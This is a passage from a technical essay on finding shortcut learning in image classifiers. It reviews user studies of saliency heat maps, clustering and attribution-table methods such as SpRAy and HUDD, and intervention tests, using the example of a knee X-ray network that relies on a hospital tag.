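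In the 2020 experiment, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and heat maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They gave a sound model median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three methods, and gave a model that relied on the background 2, 2 and 3. Most testers of the second model said the heat map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but ratings varied widely and some people recommended the model anyway.

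SmoothGrad's median of 2 here is better than its median of 3 in 2022. The type of shortcut may explain the difference. The shortcut here was the background, which fills much of the photograph, and people know without a warning that a dog classifier should use the dog. The 2022 study used tags, stripes and blur instead. This is only a guess, because the studies also differ in other ways.

Testers rejected models most firmly when the fault had nothing to do with shortcuts. For a model trained on partly wrong labels, the medians were 1, 2 and 1. People also rejected a model whose weights had been partly reset and one that had to classify unfamiliar breeds. In all three cases, they mostly based their decision on the model's wrong predictions and rarely on the maps. A model with a shortcut, however, gives mostly correct answers on familiar data, so to reject it, the reader has to trust an odd-looking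 map over a good record.

The testers could judge the predictions because they could recognise dogs. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about. That could apply to an engineer looking at knee X-rays, but not to a radiologist.

Kim and colleagues showed 50 online workers heat maps from two of the caption networks and asked how important the picture and the caption had each been to the model. One network had trained with captions that were always right, and the other with captions replaced by random words. Each worker did six tasks with four images each.

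Using the maps, workers correctly judged whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so an engineer could not have used their confidence to pick out the correct readings. For cabs, workers saw no clear difference in importance between picture and caption even when the network had trained on random captions, which could not have helped it. Whenever one of the two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, gave the right impression, the other gave the wrong one or none.

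Some of this failure may be due to the maps rather than the readers. The correct answers are also approximate for the network with accurate captions, since it may have used both sources. Still, an engineer who relied on these maps would have done no better than chance.

### Faults behind correct predictions

People are better at finding faults when they can explore. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification in Computer Vision Models?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each with a network that classified ten species of birds. They had to decide whether a company could deploy the network or needed to improve it first.

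The practitioners had much more than a heat map. The interface showed how often the network confused each pair of species, and clicking on a pair brought up photographs and maps of correct and incorrect predictions. Practitioners could also read lists of features the network seemed to use for each species, search for a feature such as "cactus", and look up what a bird expert would consider relevant.

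Balayn and colleagues planted several faults. Every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training photograph did. Some of the woodpecker photographs in the test set had no cactus, so the network made visible mistakes. Hooded mergansers appeared with water in both the training and the test photographs, so the network's answers were right even though it had learned to rely on the water.

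About two-thirds of the practitioners identified faults. The average score was 3.5 and the highest was 7, with one point for a fault with a sensible repair and half a point for a fault alone. Practitioners typically either formed a suspicion from a few maps and checked it against the feature lists, or started with the lists and then looked at individual maps.

However, the practitioners did not think of faults behind correct predictions unless the researchers prompted them. They mostly started from the network's mistakes, though some noticed a fault behind a correct prediction because its map happened to be on the same screen. The merganser fault is the one that corresponds to the hospital tag, because it doesn't show up in the test score. So the two-thirds figure mainly shows that practitioners can explain errors they already know about. It remains unclear how often they would find a hidden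 shortcut without help, but they may well do so rarely.

Two mistakes in reasoning made this worse. Some practitioners assumed that whatever a map highlighted in a correct prediction must be a good feature, and judged the features behind wrong predictions to be irrelevant. They were able to reconsider when the researchers pointed this out. Other practitioners settled on an explanation after seeing very few images. One decided that the network relied too much on colour, found more examples that seemed to confirm it, and stopped looking for anything else.

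Experience with computer vision helped, but not always. Some beginners found one fault or none because they didn't know where to start. Three very experienced people also found one or none, apparently because they didn't want to search for faults by examining features. Balayn and colleagues left these three out of the plots. The study describes no control group that worked without explanations, so it can't show how much of the success came from the maps rather than from the table of errors or an hour of concentrated attention.

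For the knee network, the obvious lesson is to show readers correct predictions as well as errors, and to tell them that a correct prediction can rest on a bad reason. Someone can give this warning without knowing about the tag, because it describes a general type of fault.

### Clinicians with a patient to diagnose

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians notice a medical network's faults in daily use. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023, which the University of Michigan describes in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The trial involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive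 pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without AI. They then diagnosed six more with an AI model's estimates, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for instance, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians saw heat maps with the estimates.

| | Change in diagnostic accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
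|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73% without AI, so the biased model reduced accuracy to about 62%. Heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of that loss (the difference from the figures in the table is due to rounding), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2 points. The maps may therefore have had no effect, lowered accuracy slightly further or recovered more than half of the loss. The trial rules out heat maps fully protecting clinicians from a biased model, but it doesn't establish that they are useless.

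The result is discouraging because the fault was easy to see in the maps. In the university's example, the map of the age-based model highlighted bones outside the lungs, where bone density indicates a patient's age. Clinicians know that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, yet some of them followed the model and diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

But the clinicians were asked to diagnose patients, not to audit the model, and their diagnostic accuracy doesn't show what they thought of it. A physician could have noticed the highlighted bones, dismissed the model's estimate and still got a difficult case wrong. Each clinician also saw only three biased estimates, which are very few for spotting a systematic fault. Many more might have mentioned the bones if an engineer had shown them 30 maps and asked what the model relied on. The trial is strong evidence against relying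 on clinicians to catch a shortcut during their normal work, but only weak evidence about a planned audit with expert readers.

### When heat maps help

Müller's review supports the distinction between diagnosing and auditing. In 47 of the 68 studies, researchers compared heat maps with a condition without explanations. Maps improved people's performance in 26 of these studies, made no difference in 33 and reduced it in 14. The counts total more than 47 because one study can have several outcomes, such as a benefit with some images and none with others. Müller warns against reading too much into these counts, which ignore the size of the effects.

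Whether a heat map helps depends more on the task than on the attribution method. Maps rarely helped people classify images themselves, whether the task was easy or hard and whether the readers were laypeople or experts. They were more useful for answering questions about the model, and the evidence was most consistent for detecting bugs and biases. This makes sense because a heat map shows where the model found its evidence, not what disease the patient has.

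Whether maps help also depends on whether the model's prediction is right. For questions about the model, maps tended to help when the prediction was wrong, and often did nothing or did harm when it was right. For diagnosis and other image tasks, maps helped only when the prediction was right. People were better at recognising that a model had relied on an artefact than that it had not, so false alarms are likely.

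This is a problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, because maps have helped least when the network is right, and a network that relies on a tag is usually right on data from the training hospitals. The engineer can help by looking for images that break the pattern, such as arthritic knees without the tag or healthy knees with it. Even a few dozen X-rays from another hospital may contain enough of these images. If the network gets them wrong, readers can ask why, which is the kind of question that the practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' study handled well.

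Heat maps can be uninformative even when a model's predictions are wrong. Müller describes experiments in which a network kept confusing two similar species of fox. Heat maps did not help people predict which species it would choose, presumably because the maps looked almost the same for both. Maps are more promising when the feature a model wrongly relies on is in a different part of the image from the one it should use.

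Adding information about what the network found in the highlighted area, such as similar images from the dataset or scores for named concepts, helped in every study that Müller covers on this point. This agrees with the 200-person experiment, in which TCAV produced the only clear rejection, although participants in that experiment also needed a warning.

Müller's overall conclusion about detecting faults is more favourable than the individual results seem to justify. The supporting evidence includes interviews in which developers said maps were useful, and experiments whose authors were disappointed with the results. The review set no minimum quality standard for the studies it included, and only about half of them reported a statistical analysis.

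There is little evidence on expert readers. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, at least 42 used laypeople, six used experts in the subject of the images, and four used AI experts. The review also provides little information about current models, because Müller searched the literature in February 2024 and most of the networks studied were older image classifiers.

### Measuring one's own readers

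None of these experiments had medical experts audit a medical network for a planted shortcut, so an engineer who wants to know how well her radiologists find such shortcuts has to test them. She could train ten knee networks with planted shortcuts, confirm each shortcut with the spurious score, and mix these networks with ten others trained on images in which the same marks appear equally often in every class. The shortcuts should vary, because a radiologist who has found a hospital tag in one network will look for tags in the others.

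Suppose a radiologist reports a shortcut in seven of the ten faulty networks and four of the ten sound ones. That is better than guessing, but how likely a report is to be right depends on how common shortcuts are. If 10 in every 100 real networks have one, the radiologist will correctly report 7 of them and wrongly report 36 of the 90 sound networks. Only 7 of the 43 reports, or 16%, will be right. Of the 57 networks that the radiologist clears, 3 will have a shortcut, so a cleared network has about a 5% chance of having one, down from 10% before the reading.

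With these numbers, a report of a shortcut justifies testing the network but not rejecting it, and a report of no shortcut is far from a guarantee that there is none. Four false alarms in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%, so the engineer would need more networks, and preferably several readers, before relying on these estimates. She should also have the radiologists read the same images and predictions without heat maps. If they find as many faults that way, the maps are not helping.

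## Searching a whole dataset of explanations instead of single heat maps

A radiologist can find a shortcut only if she reads a map of an image that contains it. Suppose the hospital tag appears on 1% of the X-rays and the engineer picks 50 at random. The chance that none of the 50 has the tag is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. She would need about 300 maps for a 95% chance of including at least one tagged X-ray, and about 630 for a 95% chance of including at least three, probably the fewest anyone would take for a pattern. Choosing images by hand doesn't solve this, because an engineer who suspects tags will pick tagged X-rays and may never look at the ones with pen marks.

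Idahl and colleagues planted such a fault in a text model by removing every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from a collection of film reviews, so that the word predicted a positive label. The trained model did no better than chance (47.5%) on test sentences with that word, but these made up less than 3.3% of the test sentences. Only explanations of these sentences show the fault, though they make it easy to notice. Idahl and colleagues object that experiments on debugging often show people only affected examples, which makes explanations look more useful than they would be in practice.

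Some faults are visible in a single heat map. Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, trained networks to recognise tumour tissue and report that this was true of a labelling bias affecting the whole dataset. The methods below matter most for faults that affect a minority of images.

### Clustering the maps of one class

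The best-known search method came from the horse example that inspired the watermark study by Clark and colleagues. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network classifier with an older type based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the local patterns in an image. Both were trained on a standard collection of photographs and scored well on horses. Relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector model it mostly highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag like this, which nobody had noticed.

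To test the suspicion, the researchers cut the tag out of horse photographs, which significantly weakened the Fisher vector model's decision but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These tests are convincing evidence that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag, even though Clark and colleagues found that heat maps can highlight a watermark whether or not a network relies on it.

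Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag by looking at individual maps. That was feasible because the tag was common: ten random horse photographs would include at least one tag 89% of the time. For rarer faults they proposed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class, using relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the comparison and makes it statistically easier.
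3. Group the maps by spectral clustering, which links similar maps and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them.
4. Use the eigenvalues of the resulting network of links to judge how many groups there are. If the maps fell into four completely separate groups, the first four eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would not. Values such as 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40 therefore suggest four groups.
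5. Show the groups to a person, who works out what each has in common and looks for unusual ones.

SpRAy grouped the Fisher vector model's heat maps for horse images into four clusters. One cluster highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted wooden hurdles and other signs of riding. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape.

SpRAy's more impressive result was finding that the neural network had learned to use padding to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the others at the edges. On aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. Researchers had already looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing that the network used it. SpRAy revealed this because the aeroplane maps fell into clearly separate clusters, and Lapuschkin and colleagues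 confirmed that changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

The paper's claim that SpRAy summarises the model's strategies "without any human interaction" is true only of the grouping. A person looked at a cluster, decided what the bright areas had in common, and described the strategy as "detect wooden hurdles", but someone else might have said "detect a riding arena".

SpRAy also compares maps by position. Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that a watermark whose position varies between images would probably end up in several clusters. This already happened with the horse tag, which appears in different places in portrait and landscape photographs. If 50 of 5,000 knee X-rays have a tag and technicians place it in any of the four corners, each corner has only about a dozen maps, which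 the algorithm could easily absorb into a larger cluster.

### Clustering the errors

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, cluster only the images that a network gets wrong. They developed their method, HUDD, with a company that makes in-car sensors, including some that track where a driver is looking. Safety standards require such companies to identify the situations in which a system might fail.

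HUDD computes relevance maps for the network's internal layers as well as its input. It measures the distance between two images as the Euclidean distance between their maps. The algorithm starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variation. It repeats this for every layer and keeps the layer with the most compact clusters. An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and decides why the network failed on them.

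The gaze network made 5,371 errors, which HUDD sorted into 16 clusters. Viewing five images per cluster means viewing 80 images, or 1.5% of the errors. In some clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. One cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction the network had no category for. More training images could help with the boundary cases, but recognizing a straight-ahead gaze requires a new category.

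Fahmy and colleagues used simulated faces to check whether the clusters corresponded to plausible causes, because the simulator records properties such as head angle and eyelid opening. A cluster passed if its images varied at least 50% less in some property than the errors as a whole, and if their average for that property was close to a value the researchers had listed as risky. For gaze, 13 of 15 clusters passed (the paper elsewhere counts 16), compared with 8 of 14 for detecting closed eyes and 15 of 17 for head position. The two head-position clusters that failed showed faces with visible white teeth, which the training images lacked. The researchers had no measurement for teeth, so a person had to notice this pattern in the images.

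HUDD also selects new images for retraining whose maps are close to those in the clusters. This raised accuracy by between 0.28 and 30.24 percentage points across six networks, but most of the improvement came from having more data. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen new images and retraining on those worked nearly as well, and HUDD's lead over the better of two such baselines was between 0.30 and 2.08 points. The largest gain was for a network that locates facial landmarks, where HUDD raised accuracy from 45.0% to 75.2% and the better baseline reached 73.8%.

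Fahmy and colleagues argue that inspecting the clusters requires no particular skill, but they left a study with real engineers for later. A follow-up, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), describes engineers using domain knowledge to judge how likely each failure is, how dangerous it would be and what to do about it, which sounds like skilled work. Because HUDD starts from errors, it also can't find a hospital tag that has so far led the knee network only to correct answers.

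### Counting instead of looking

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, compare each heat map with a region that a person has marked as relevant. If G is the set of pixels the person marked and S the set of pixels the map treats as important, they calculate three scores:

- Ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|, the share of the marked region that the map highlights.
- Saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|, the share of the highlighted area that lies in the marked region.
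- IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|, the overlap divided by the combined area.

Suppose a radiologist's outline of the knee joint covers 100 pixels, and the heat map highlights 50 pixels, 40 of them inside the outline. Ground truth coverage is 0.40, saliency coverage is 0.80 and IoU is 40/110, or about 0.36. If the map highlighted only the hospital tag, all three would be zero.

The engineer can now sort thousands of X-rays by saliency coverage and start with the correct predictions that score lowest. This helps because practitioners rarely look for faults behind correct predictions unless prompted. In one of Boggust and colleagues' examples, a correctly classified electric locomotive scored low because the model relied on the surrounding tracks. Boggust and colleagues define eight patterns by combining the scores with whether the prediction was right. These include "human aligned", where the model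 and the person agree, and "distractor", where a wrong prediction depends mostly on the context.

However, the scores depend on the outline, and the seven radiologists in the muscle study drew very different outlines of the same scan. The scores also depend on the engineer's cut-off for "important". And a network can get a perfect score by using the wrong property of the right region, as the glaucoma networks did with the size of the optic disc.

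Segment Attribution Tables, which Hinns and Martens propose, replace the single outline with many named parts. A segmentation model divides each image into parts such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark", and the method averages the importance of the pixels in each part:

āᵢ = (1/Zᵢ) × Σ A(x, y)

where A is the heat map, the sum covers the pixels of segment i, and Zᵢ is the number of those pixels. It discards the sign only after averaging, so a segment whose pixels push the score in opposite directions gets a low value. Averaging again over all images gives one table for the whole dataset. Because the table groups by name and not by position, a watermark counts as the same thing in any corner.

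To test this on rare shortcuts, Hinns and Martens added watermarks to random corners of zebra photographs and trained networks to distinguish zebras from horses, varying the share of zebra photographs with a watermark. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once that share reached about 15%. At 25%, the networks' accuracy on clean and watermarked test images differed by only 3.6 points, so accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the shortcut. The gap eventually grew to 50 points, at which stage the network classified every watermarked image as a zebra and every other image as a horse.

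The result is encouraging, but the search was easy in two ways. The watermark was rare in training, but every image used for the tables had one. "Watermark" was also already on the list of twelve segments, where it had replaced "neck". For an earlier experiment, the researchers had asked ChatGPT for parts typical of each class and edited its answers. A list of typical zebra parts wouldn't include a watermark unless somebody suspected one. The segmentation model can also choose its own segments, which would be better for finding an unknown shortcut, but the watermark experiment didn't test that.

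A segment's rank in the table also depends on how the table treats images that lack it. In one of the paper's examples, the watermark has an average importance of 0.0135 and the mane 0.0051. Suppose only 15% of the images had a watermark but all had a mane. If images without a watermark count as zero, the watermark's average falls to 0.0020, below the mane's. If those images are left out, its average stays at 0.0135, but then a segment found in just two odd images can also top the table. Hinns and Martens sensibly offer both versions and show how many images contain each segment.

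Segment names are one way to summarise a model by concepts. TCAV is another, but Hinns and Martens object that concept methods often need special datasets or retraining and can produce concepts that people don't recognise. Their own earlier method, counterfactual frequency tables, edits the named segments and counts how often each edit changes the prediction. This method is closer to a test of the model, but it is slow and finds no explanation for some images.

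### Grouping the images themselves

Slice discovery algorithms search for a model's weaknesses without using heat maps. They convert each image into a list of numbers that describes its content, then look for slices, which are groups of similar images on which the model often fails. A person looks at each slice and describes where the model underperforms, for example "stop signs in snow".

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether these descriptions are correct. They ran two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on a network that detects everyday objects in photographs, and made groups of randomly chosen errors as a baseline. Fifteen participants saw 40 slices between them and described where the network did badly. For each description, the researchers collected up to 40 new images that matched it and compared the network's accuracy on them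 with its accuracy on the object in general. They counted a description as correct if accuracy on the matching images was lower by more than a chosen threshold, such as 20 points.

Participants were more likely to be correct with the algorithms' slices than with random errors, but they were still sometimes wrong. Different people often described the same slice differently. The number of images in a slice, out of 20, that matched a description was not significantly associated with whether the description was correct.

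The last result has a simple explanation. Suppose a network detects 70% of stop signs, with or without snow. It fails on 300 of 1,000 snowy photographs, and an algorithm can easily gather 20 of those into a slice. Every image in the slice is a snowy failure, even though snow doesn't affect the detection rate. To discover this, someone has to look at snowy photographs outside the slice. The same applies to HUDD's clusters and to any cluster of heat maps that seems to have an obvious theme.

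Earlier evaluations often treated a slice as good if the researchers could find a description that fitted most of its images. Johnson and colleagues' results suggest that this test mainly measures how easy a slice is to describe.

### Names written by a language model

If people name the same cluster differently, a language model could name it instead. Johnson and colleagues mention that earlier machine-written descriptions of slices were often nonsensical. Language models have since improved, and researchers now use them to describe other language models' internal features, which are far too numerous to inspect by hand.

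These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. One language model reads snippets of text that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. Another uses the description to predict which snippets activate the feature, and the description gets a high score if the predictions are right.

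Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *DECODE* that this leaves language models checking each other's work. They built a tool that involves people in the checking and tried it on 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9b, an open language model. Three language models had described each feature. Three experts then decided whether the descriptions fitted and, if not, whether the fault lay with the description or the feature. Each expert assigned between 85 and 106 features to a final category by hand, and a simple classifier extended those decisions to the rest.

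Two of the experts read the text snippets first and formed their own idea of the pattern before looking at what the language models agreed on. The third read the machine-written phrases first and then searched the snippets for them. For one feature, this expert looked for the word "missing", found few matches and rejected the descriptions, but later realised that the snippets expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". This expert reversed three such judgements. The automatic scores had little influence on any of the experts.

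All three experts concluded that about half of the features had good descriptions and that most failures came from features with no clear pattern. They disagreed much more about details. The number of features whose descriptions supposedly missed a pattern in spelling or word form was 70 for one expert, 1,187 for another and 820 for the third. Each expert had put only three to six features in that category by hand. The rest came from the classifier, which magnified the small differences between them. On features that more than one expert had judged by hand, agreement (kappa) was between 0.48 and 0.66.

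The researchers compared the experts' and the classifier's decisions with a reference set of 233 features, which one of the researchers had labelled with help from a language model. The experts scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on macro-F1, which averages performance over the categories and equals 1 for perfect answers. The classifier scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The comparison is a little unfair to the classifier, because the reference set consists of difficult features that the tool deliberately gave the experts. The reference set is also not an independent standard. Still, the classifier's low scores are a reason to be cautious about extending a few human judgements to thousands of cases.

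Automatic scoring alone identified only 10% of the features that had no clear pattern, while the experts identified between 67% and 87%. The descriptions of 58% of these features passed the automatic scoring. A fluent description can therefore make a meaningless group look meaningful. The same could happen if a language model named clusters of heat maps, although DECODE didn't test images.

Reading features one at a time also hides some faults. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had a feature of its own. Each description looked accurate on its own, and only comparing them revealed the arbitrary split. An engineer reading clusters should likewise compare neighbouring ones. Doing so might have shown at once that SpRAy's two tag clusters belonged together.

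### What people still decide

| Method | Can it find a shortcut behind correct predictions? | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | Yes, if the affected images have similar maps | What each cluster has in common |
| HUDD | No, because it uses only errors | Why the network failed on each cluster |
| Shared Interest | Yes, if the shortcut lies outside the marked region | Where the relevant region is |
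| Segment Attribution Tables | Yes, if the segmentation model finds it | Which segments to look for |
| Slice discovery | Only if it causes errors in the available data | What the images in a slice share |

With every method, someone also has to decide whether the pattern is a fault, which depends on what the model is for.

Searching the whole dataset covers more than reading single heat maps, as the aeroplane padding shows. It is also more repeatable, because the same maps and settings should produce much the same clusters or tables for everyone. People may still interpret those results differently, but measuring their disagreement takes fewer readings. If five engineers each read five images from each of HUDD's 16 gaze clusters, they would make 400 readings, whereas a single engineer would need 5,371 to look at every error once.

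For the knee network, the engineer could cluster the heat maps of all X-rays, including those the network got right, and give every cluster to several radiologists. Each radiologist would look at the images and name the cluster before seeing the names suggested by the others or by a language model. The engineer could then, like Johnson and colleagues, collect X-rays that match each name but fall outside the cluster. If the radiologists call one cluster "hospital tag" and another "bright bone edge", she has two suspicions specific enough to test on the network.

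## Testing a suspected weakness by changing the input or the model

A name such as "hospital tag" is specific enough to yield a prediction. If the knee network relies on the tag, adding it to an X-ray should raise the arthritis score, removing it should lower the score, and adding a different patch of the same size should do neither. An intervention test makes such a change and measures the effect on the output. If two radiologists disagree about a heat map and their readings predict different results, they can write down their predictions before the engineer runs the test and compare them with the result, instead of trying to persuade each other.

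### Two readings, two predictions

Suppose a heat map highlights one corner of a knee X-ray. One radiologist thinks the network recognises the hospital's tag. Another thinks it responds to any bright rectangle, because X-rays from one machine often have an overexposed corner. An engineer collects 400 X-rays that the network does not classify as arthritis and makes two copies of each. She adds the tag to one copy and a blank patch of the same size and average brightness to the other.

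| Edit | First radiologist's prediction | Second radiologist's prediction | Images that move to class j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the tag | Most images move | Most images move | 352 of 400 (0.88) |
| Add the blank patch | Few images move | Most images move | 20 of 400 (0.05) |

The results support the first radiologist. The 0.88 is the spurious score from the experiments with planted faults. Both radiologists predicted it, so it could not have settled the disagreement alone. With 400 images, the margin of error is about three percentage points for the tag and two for the patch, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

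The blank patch also rules out some other explanations. It should have changed the network's predictions for many images too if the tag had covered anatomy that the network needed, if any foreign object in the corner confused the network, or if these 400 images were so close to the decision boundary that any change would push them across it. But the blank patch has no lettering, so the network might be responding to any text rather than to this particular tag. The engineer could test this by adding another hospital's tag, or the same tag with its letters shuffled.

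Tests can also separate the effect of a region's content from the effect of its position. The saliency maps in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* often highlighted the shoulders. When the researchers moved the collarbone region of an X-ray to the top border of the image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose. This suggests that the position of the shoulders in the frame mattered, which a reader could hardly have learned from the maps alone.

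### Why a suspicion needs a test

As the example of 100 networks showed, most reports of a shortcut are false alarms when shortcuts are rare. Suppose readers consider 1,000 features, of which the network uses 50. The readers flag 80% of those 50, which is 40, and 30% of the other 950, which is 285. Only 40 of the 325 flags, or about 12%, are right. A test can improve those odds.

The engineer now tests every flagged feature with an intervention that detects 90% of the features the model uses and wrongly confirms 5% of those it doesn't. The test confirms 36 of the 40 flagged features that the model uses and about 14 of the 285 that it doesn't, so about 72% of the confirmed suspicions are right. It can't detect the 10 features that the model uses but no reader flagged.

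The 72% figure depends on the readers and the test making unrelated mistakes. It may be too high, because a patch that stands out can both catch a reader's eye and disturb the network when covered. If the test wrongly confirmed 20% of the unused features that readers had flagged, or 57 features, only 39% of the confirmed suspicions would be right. A matched control is the best protection against such shared mistakes.

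In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test suspected weaknesses in real text classifiers, which read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction in the training data (odds ratio 2.86), but a network trained on that data does not necessarily use the word.

For their first check, which requires no editing, they took examples that contain a suspected feature but whose correct label differs from the one the feature suggests, and counted how often the network gave the suggested label anyway. They compared this with the rate for examples without the feature. For the knee network, the equivalent would be to compare false alarm rates on healthy knees with and without the tag. This takes little effort and is worth doing first, but the two groups of patients may differ in other ways, such as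 age.

For each feature that passed this check, a language model rewrote each example to remove the feature without changing how the two sentences relate. A program confirmed that the feature was gone, and a second language model checked that the relation was still the same. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a feature as used if removing it lowered the probability of the suggested label significantly and by more than a preset minimum.

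They tested ten features that were reliably associated with a label. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six, although both networks had trained on the same data. Neither network used one of the features, which had an odds ratio of 10. An engineer who confirms a suspicion in one network therefore has to test it again in the next. The success rates are far above the 5% in the example because these features had already passed strict statistical filters, and several were well-known biases.

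In film reviews, the same procedure found that the networks used none of 13 candidate features, most of them presumably words of praise or criticism. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct, since such words are what the task is about. The result may also come from how the test works. If an edit has to remove "wonderful" but keep the review positive, it will probably add another word of praise, and the output will hardly change. So the result shows that the networks didn't depend on those particular words, but they may still have relied on praise in general.

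### Removing and inserting a feature

The simplest way to remove something from an image is to paint it black, but *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) shows that the blacked-out areas can themselves change a model's prediction. When the researchers blacked out small squares in a photograph of a flatworm, a convolutional network labeled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. The network seemed to respond to the pattern of black squares. Across many photographs, predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant regions first. After a quarter of the image was gone, the predictions had little to do with its content.

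This can also make the removal check for heat maps unreliable. Blacking out the regions that an attribution method ranked highest changed the convolutional network's predictions about as often as blacking out random regions. An engineer might conclude that the map was wrong when the black squares themselves caused the result.

Vision transformers largely avoid this problem because they process an image as a set of patches, so the engineer can leave patches out instead of painting over them. For convolutional networks, Jain and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining with half of the patches randomly blacked out, but the engineer is then testing the retrained network, not the one the hospital wants to use. Covering a hospital tag may do less damage because the tag is small, and the engineer can measure that damage by covering an equally large piece of empty background.

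Inpainting software fills the gap with content that matches the surroundings. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes inpainting and blurring as good ways to remove a region, but notes that the choice of inpainter or blur can cause new problems. For instance, an inpainting model trained on X-rays from the same hospital might fill the empty corner with a new tag. Blurring the tag leaves a bright smudge that the network may still be able to use.

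Inserting a feature can also cause problems, because a pasted tag may have sharper edges than a real one or lie on top of bone. Swapping tags between images, as in the COVID-19 study, keeps the images more natural because each one still has one tag.

Adding and removing a tag also test different things. Adding one to an image of a healthy knee shows whether the tag is enough to change the network's decision. Removing one from an image of an arthritic knee shows whether the tag was necessary for the decision. The decision may stay the same because the narrowed joint is still there, so an engineer who tried only removal could wrongly clear a network that would diagnose arthritis in every healthy patient with a tag.

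### Generating a changed image

Many suspected features can't be cut out of an image or pasted in. In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) studied a network that detects smiles. Its heat maps concentrated on the mouth, as one would hope. The researchers then used an image generator to let users change one aspect of a face and see the new score. Darker skin and hair turned an uncertain prediction into a confident "not smiling", and more makeup turned it into a confident "smiling", though the mouth barely changed. On some faces, closing an open mouth hardly lowered the smile score.

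These edits give good reason to suspect the network, but they are weak evidence of how it behaves in general. The smile experiment covered only five faces, and the effects varied. Darkening the skin on one face did not change the network's confident prediction of "smiling", and makeup had the opposite effect on another. The edit that darkened the skin also slightly enlarged the eyes, which could have affected the score. Kirchler and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias may persist even when users can test their ideas. Someone who can try any number of edits will probably find one that seems to confirm their suspicion, so it is better to choose the edit in advance and apply it to several hundred images.

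An algorithm can also choose the edit by searching for a realistic change that reverses the model's decision. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows two such edits for a smile classifier. One changed the mouth so that the person smiled. The other left the mouth alone and made a watermark more opaque, which suggests that the classifier may use the watermark as a shortcut. An engineer could then test this by varying the watermark's opacity on many other images.

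Image generators often change more than the user asked for. *RoentMod* describes a tool that adds a disease to a chest X-ray on request. A radiologist and a radiology resident examined 400 edited images each and judged 93% of them realistic. But an enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images that were only supposed to gain fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those that were supposed to gain something else.

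This makes the test results harder to interpret. The researchers added one disease at a time and found that existing diagnostic networks also raised their scores for other diseases, which they attribute to shortcuts. But a higher score for an enlarged heart may be correct, because the edit may have enlarged the heart. A higher score for a hernia is better evidence of a shortcut, since the tool rarely added unrelated conditions. The researchers also warn that edits may contain changes too subtle for people to see. And because the readers saw only edited X-rays, we don't know how often they would have called a real one unrealistic.

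A useful control is to run the image through the generator without asking for any change. If the network's output shifts anyway, the generator itself causes at least that much of the effect.

### Features that affect the whole image

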